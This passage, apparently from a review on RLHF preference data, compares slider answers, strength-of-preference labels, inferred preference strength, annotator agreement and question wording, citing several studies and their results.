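The reward in this work is a weighted sum of known features, such as the path's height and speed. A choice between two paths shows only which one the weights should favour, while a slider answer between the ends gives an equation in the weights and $c$. With ten features there are eleven unknowns, but only their ratios matter, so ten error-free answers would normally be enough to determine them. A neural reward model has far too many parameters for this calculation to apply, but it could still learn more from a slider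 answer than from a choice.

In a driving simulation, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with choices that included an "about equal" option. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, with 1 as a perfect match. After 20 randomly chosen questions, the match was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with choices. When an algorithm picked informative questions, the match was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices. The slider improved behaviour less than it improved the weights. With the informative questions, the learned path earned 97% of the best possible reward with choices and 100% with the slider.

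The simulated people followed the model that the learner assumed. Two studies with real people, of 18 and 14 participants, gave more mixed results. Participants taught a robot how to bring someone a drink, answering ten questions in each format. The slider data produced better predictions of their answers to new questions (p < 0.001), but the new questions also used sliders, which favoured the model trained on slider data. When participants saw the paths the robot had learned, they didn't rate the one learned from sliders significantly higher in either study. They also found choices slightly easier than sliders and no less expressive.

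The answers were also noisy. Based on pilot trials, the researchers assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the slider, or 17.5 points out of 100, compared with 5 points in the main simulations. Someone who meant 70 to 30 could easily answer 53 to 47 or 88 to 12. If the average split equalled the probability of a choice, an answer with this much noise around a 75 to 25 split would be worth about six choices, instead of the 19 calculated earlier. Wilde and colleagues suspect that some of this apparent noise comes from errors in their model of the answers.

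The slider results probably carry over best to a single annotator who judges many responses to similar prompts. Each participant taught the robot one task, so using the same $c$ for every pair was reasonable. That is much less reasonable when one pair is about a medical dose and the next is about prose. Wilde and colleagues suggest extending the slider to several paths by letting people pick a point inside a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. This would be a constant-sum question with several options, and they leave open whether people could answer it reliably.

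### Strength without a number

Annotators can say which of two preferences is stronger without assigning numbers. This is the ordinal version of dividing a budget between two prompts, since it records which improvement would get more credits but not how many more.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a loss for answers about which of two preferences is stronger. The loss uses the reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. In that step, training adjusts only the reward gap of the stronger preference, because it could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker one.

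The strengths came from language models, not people. Chittepu and colleagues took score differences from UltraFeedback, used them to decide which preference in each comparison was stronger, and then discarded the scores. They compared two ways of choosing what to compare:

- When every preference served equally often as the stronger one, the trained model ranked held-out responses about 8 percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline, even though one baseline had access to the scores themselves.
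- When they drew the comparisons at random, strong preferences got more training. Ranking accuracy was lower, but the reward gaps tracked the score differences best and the model wrote better responses.

The model with the highest ranking accuracy did not write the best responses. Accuracy gives trivial and serious pairs equal weight, so a method can raise it by getting more of the trivial pairs right. This is a reason to be careful about using RewardBench scores as evidence about strength labels.

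When a language model made the comparisons directly, only the quality of the responses improved. A human annotator would have to read two prompts and four responses for each comparison. With 300-word responses, that is about five minutes of reading for one bit of information, although a developer could reuse pairs the annotator has already judged.

Other researchers infer preference strength from the original win-loss labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's preference data and used the average reward gap as the strength of each preference. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning the models favoured the response the annotator had rejected. The gap predicted labelling errors well. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 validation pairs with the largest gaps,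 54% of those with gaps near zero and only 16% of those with the most negative gaps. Reversing the labels of the fifth of the training data with the lowest gaps improved accuracy.

This method can clean a dataset, but it can't recover intensity that the annotators never recorded, because all ten models learned from the same choices. Response times do add information from the annotator. ResponseRank, a ranking method that Kaufmann and colleagues designed for such signals, reduced the amount of data needed in simulations. But a fast answer may show only that a difference is obvious, since an annotator can spot a spelling mistake faster than an overdose.

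The ten-model study also tested soft labels and margins on the strongest tenth of the pairs. With ordinary labels, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero and the model learned superficial patterns. Soft labels improved accuracy considerably, but margins helped only a little because the gaps were already large. Point splits would automatically act as soft labels, unless annotators split the points 100 to 0.

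### Pairs close to a tie

HelpSteer2-Preference dropped pairs on which people disagreed, and the ten-model study seems to support that decision. In that study, a reward model trained only on pairs with inferred preference strengths near zero was right about half the time, no better than guessing. But such pairs may still be useful when combined with others.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how agreement between annotators affects reward model accuracy, using summaries that more than one person had compared. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the lowest agreement, one with the highest, one with a balanced range, and one selected at random. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced by far the least accurate.

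They then compared the models' rewards with experts' ratings of other summaries. The table shows rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Agreement in training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
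| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model trained on clear-cut comparisons was best at judging factual consistency, while the one trained on a range of clear and close comparisons was best at judging coherence and relevance. Each result comes from one model and the training sets were small, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The pattern is still plausible, because people tend to agree about factual errors, and a dataset without close calls gives a model few chances to learn about subtler qualities. Summaries from a language model trained with the balanced reward model also overlapped more with reference summaries.

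These comparisons used hard labels, so a pair with 11 votes on each side could enter the training set as a win for either summary. An equal point split would have recorded the same opinion without arbitrarily picking a winner. The sensible default for point splits is therefore to keep answers near 50 as soft labels and remove only those from people who couldn't judge.

### Changing the question

All these methods choose a loss to suit the answers people give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to influence how people answer so that the loss would fit. Their participants learned the rules of a simple driving game, including how many points each event was worth, and then compared short stretches of driving.

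There are at least two reasonable ways to make such a comparison. One is to add up the points each driver earned, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to ask how far each driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones, which they call regret. A driver who collects a coin while heading away from the goal can win on points and lose on decisions. The researchers tried to push people towards one standard or the other, then checked how well the answers fitted it and how good the learned rewards were:

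| Intervention | People per group | Effect when aiming for partial return | Effect when aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant total for each path | 39 to 43 | Better fit, better rewards | Better fit, better rewards |
| Train people in the same game | 10 | Better fit, worse rewards | Better fit, better rewards |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Better fit, better rewards | No better fit, better rewards |
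| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly better fit, better rewards | No clear change in fit, better rewards |

Developers can't display the totals in practice, because doing so requires the reward function they want to learn. Rewording the question takes little effort. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", moved answers towards partial return (p < 0.05). But rewording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with chance events, the researchers designed the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" for a third standard, but it significantly improved the fit to regret.

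The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as independent, although each person gave many. The researchers judged the learned rewards from graphs, without significance tests. They note that the standards they studied mostly coincide when people compare single responses from a language model, so the effect sizes don't carry over to that setting.

The basic finding is still relevant to point splits, which have more possible meanings than a choice does. "How many out of 100 people would prefer this response?" and "How much better is this response?" have different answers, and if the only instruction is "divide 100 points", each annotator has to decide which question to answer. A short training session with feedback could make annotators more consistent, though it would also tire them somewhat. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is why training people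 to judge regret didn't carry over to the new game.

A better fit doesn't always improve the reward model, however. People trained to add up points did so more faithfully, but the reward model learned from their answers performed worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return, which can leave the true rewards undetermined even when people apply it correctly. Training annotators to split points in exact proportion to value carries a similar risk, because giving them a new budget for each prompt would still leave the trade-offs between prompts undetermined.
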